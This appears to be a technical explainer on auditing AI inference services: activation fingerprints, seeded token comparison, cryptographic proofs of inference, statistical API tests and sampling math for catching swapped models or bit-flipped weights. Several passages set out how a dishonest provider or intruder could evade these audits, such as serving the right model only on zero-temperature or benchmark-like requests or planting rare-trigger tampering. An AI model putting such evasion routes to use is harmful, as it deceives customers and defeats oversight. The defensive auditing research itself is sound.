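1. Once every 32 tokens, the server takes the activations in the model's last hidden layer and keeps the 128 largest, with their positions.
2. It encodes them as a polynomial and sends the result, a fingerprint of 258 bytes, with the answer.
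3. The auditor runs the prompt and answer through a trusted copy of the model and finds the 128 largest activations at the same points.
4. The auditor compares the exponents and fractions of the two sets of numbers. In BF16, the answer fails if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the fractions differ by too much on average.

The method uses large activations because rounding affects them less than small ones. The tests show a wide gap between honest runs and major changes:

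| Comparison | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model on different GPUs or with different attention software | At most 28 |
| Same model with a hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed changes. However, they chose the thresholds after looking at some of the same results, so the error rates on new data could be higher. The fingerprints take little time to make and check. For Llama-2-13B, making them added 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking them took 81 milliseconds.

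Smaller changes are harder to detect. Early tests with FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, gave results close to those for BF16. According to the paper, slight fine-tuning is likely to be even harder to detect. The fingerprint also doesn't show that the model generated the text. A dishonest provider, or an intruder who controlled the server, could write any answer, run it through the correct model, and send a valid fingerprint.

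*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a model on computers that its developers didn't control, using TOPLOC to check the answers those computers generated. Checking was up to 100 times as fast as generating the answers, and the developers could speed it up further by checking only a random sample. The computers' owners didn't know which answers would be checked, and they lost rewards if an answer failed.

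### Comparing tokens with a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR also checks how the server chose each token, and it needs only the text and the seed. Many serving engines give each possible token a score from the model, add random noise, and choose the token with the highest total:

total = model score + temperature × noise

The temperature controls how much the noise matters. Suppose the temperature is 1, the model scores "Paris" at 4.0 and "Lyon" at 3.0, and the seed produces noise of 0.2 and 1.5. The totals are 4.2 and 4.5, so the server should return "Lyon". If it returns "Paris" instead, the auditor records a gap of 0.3. A very small gap could come from rounding, but a gap of 4 probably means something else went wrong.

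The auditor caps the largest gaps, averages them over many tokens, and compares the result with honest runs. In tests on three models, with about a million tokens for each setup, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Token-DiFR almost perfectly separated models quantized to 4 bits from honest ones within 300 tokens. Detecting a KV cache stored in FP8 usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

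Results were worse when the auditor had to accept several types of GPU as honest. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the standard score couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. It also missed a simulated bug that chose randomly between the top two tokens 1% of the time. The auditor could detect both by using the same hardware and software as the provider, or by using scores that gave more weight to rare, large gaps.

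Activation-DiFR, a second method from the same team, compares compressed activations and can detect 4-bit quantization from two tokens. It needs less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. For example, to detect an FP8 KV cache in Llama 3.1 8B, it needed about 0.3 bytes per token, compared with TOPLOC's 0.6. Like TOPLOC, it can't show that the model generated the text.

All of these methods require the model's weights, so customers can use them only for open models. Providers of closed models can check their own servers or give an auditor access to the weights.

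A customer can already test an open-model service by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the sampling noise and the need for a seed. A dishonest provider could evade this test by serving the correct model only for zero-temperature requests. But a weight flipped in memory affects requests at every temperature. The test is therefore more useful against tampering by an intruder than against cheating by the provider.

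### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof lets the customer check an answer without having the weights or running the model. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value computed from the weights that ties the provider to those weights without listing them. With each answer, the provider sends a proof that the committed model produces that answer from the customer's prompt. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights.

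These proofs use random tests, much like the matrix checksums described earlier. The prover must first commit to the values it calculated. It then hashes the commitment to get the random numbers for the test, so it can't adjust its values to suit them. An incorrect calculation has a negligible chance of passing.

The calculation has to be exact, so most systems replace the floating-point model with an integer version. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) measures how this affects accuracy. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the BF16 model at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. On the MMLU benchmark, the integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals.

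The largest model with a published proving time appears to be Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Anthropic and its collaborators proved an integer version with 4-bit weights using FlashProve, a research prototype released in November 2026. FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second on one H100, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

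The table also includes Sable and an older system, zkLLM, which *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested on Llama-2-7B. The systems ran on different hardware, so their times are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one inference | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |
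| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | 19 seconds on one CPU core |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token request, averaged over a batch | 18.8 MB | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads |

FlashProve reaches this speed by proving 24 requests at once, so a full batch takes

24 × 1,024 ÷ 111 ≈ 221 seconds

or nearly four minutes. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as processing the same text in vLLM, so a provider couldn't afford to prove every answer in an ordinary chat service. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, or about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request.

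FlashProve and Sable also differ in what their proofs cover. By default, FlashProve checks only one generated token per request. Another setting checks the whole answer, but it accepts tokens that aren't the model's first choice. FlashProve can't check random sampling or contexts longer than 1,024 tokens. Sable covers every token of an answer and can check sampling from a known seed, but its proofs gradually reveal the weights, so Solberg recommends Sable for open models.

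A provider also can't add these proofs to its existing service without changing the model it serves. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that FlashProve's team compared 192 ordinary, untampered floating-point answers with the integer model's choices, and none matched at every position. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, claims to prove answers from unmodified floating-point servers with random sampling. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its main proof took 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

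*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reduces the time needed for verification by checking only part of the calculation. The server commits to all the intermediate values, and the customer checks a few of them along random paths through the model. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check took 12.4 milliseconds.

This method is better at detecting swapped models than flipped bits. A flipped bit in one weight of a matrix directly affects only one output value per token. Every later value is computed correctly from the wrong one, so the check finds the error only if it happens to pick the wrong value itself. A full proof doesn't have this gap, because every step it covers must agree with the committed weights.

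### Tests that use only the API

A customer without seeds, fingerprints or proofs can still compare a service's answers statistically with those of a trusted copy. One approach, called maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much the two sets of text differ. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) gets one answer from the service for each prompt and, typically, 100 from the trusted copy, then uses the trusted copy's probabilities to rank the service's answer among the others. If both models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the models probably differ if the service's answers keep ranking near one end.

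These tests can miss fairly large changes. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the rank test couldn't reliably distinguish models quantized to 8 bits from the originals. Their own experiments show that a simpler test, based on the probability the trusted copy assigns to each answer, is easy to fool. A provider could serve a 4-bit model and adjust the temperature until the average looked normal.

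A dishonest provider can also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a provider might recognise benchmark questions and use the advertised model only for those. Test prompts therefore need to look like ordinary traffic.

Rare faults are even harder for statistical tests to detect. If a flipped bit changes the answer to only one question, the service's other answers can look normal, and the tests will miss the fault unless they include a question about that subject.

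### How many answers to re-run

A swapped model usually affects every answer, but tampered memory may affect only one copy of the model. If a provider runs 100 copies and one gives altered answers, about 1% of responses will be altered. Suppose the auditor also re-runs a random 1% of responses. The chance that any given response is both altered and re-run is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. After 10,000 responses, the chance of having re-run at least one altered response is

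1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

It takes about 30,000 responses to reach 95%. At 20 responses a second, that is 25 minutes.

Tampering that acts only on a rare trigger can go undetected for much longer. If it alters one response in a million and the auditor re-runs 1% of responses, the provider must serve 100 million responses before the auditor has a 63% chance of having re-run an altered one. At 20 responses a second, that takes about 58 days. However rare the trigger is, the auditor re-runs the first altered response after an average of about 100 altered responses. If an attacker alters only one response, to give one person a false answer, there is a 99% chance that the auditor will not re-run it.

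An auditor who re-runs an altered response can still miss a single false fact, because Token-DiFR averages its gaps over many tokens. One gap of 7.5 adds only 0.0015 to the average over 5,000 tokens. An auditor looking for planted answers should examine the largest gaps separately. Karvonen and colleagues also got better results on rare bugs when they capped only the most extreme gaps.

### Swapped models and flipped bits

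TOPLOC's experiments tested different models, prompts and number formats. DiFR's main experiments tested quantization, temperature, seeds and sampling bugs. Neither set of experiments flipped individual bits in memory, so their error rates don't show how well the methods would detect a bit-flip attack. DiFR's simulated bug is the most similar to such an attack because it affects only 1% of tokens, but it changes how the server chooses tokens and leaves the weights unchanged.

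A flip that made one weight enormous would probably be easy to detect, because it would disrupt activations throughout the model. The small sets of flips that plant one false answer are harder to detect. TOPLOC allows up to 38 of 128 exponents to differ, so such an attack might stay within the limit on most prompts. But when someone asks the targeted question, the false answer should produce a large gap in Token-DiFR, because the unaltered model gives that answer a low probability.

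Checks from outside can detect a wrong answer whether it came from altered weights, a corrupted KV cache, changed GPU code, or an intruder who edited the text after the model produced it. This is an advantage over hashing the weights inside the server. According to Infobae, Anthropic lists detecting compromised servers as a possible use of FlashProve. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting about AI verification, notes that developers have their own reasons to use such proofs, because the proofs could reveal insider tampering.

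### Finding the cause of a mismatch

A mismatch doesn't show why the two results differ. The provider may have used a different number format, added a hidden system prompt, or split the text into tokens differently. The server may have a software bug or a faulty GPU, or someone may have tampered with its memory. The auditor's own copy could also be wrong.

Even an ordinary choice of software can look suspicious. In the DiFR tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, running the correct model with Hugging Face's software caused differences about as large as storing the KV cache in FP8. Karvonen and colleagues left those runs out of their main set of honest results and say users have to decide which differences to accept.

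An auditor who finds a mismatch can repeat the check on a second trusted machine to rule out a fault in their own. The provider can then identify which copy of the model produced the answer and hash its weights before anyone restarts it. If the hash matches the expected value, the provider has to check the KV cache, the GPU code, the processor, and the software that handled the request.
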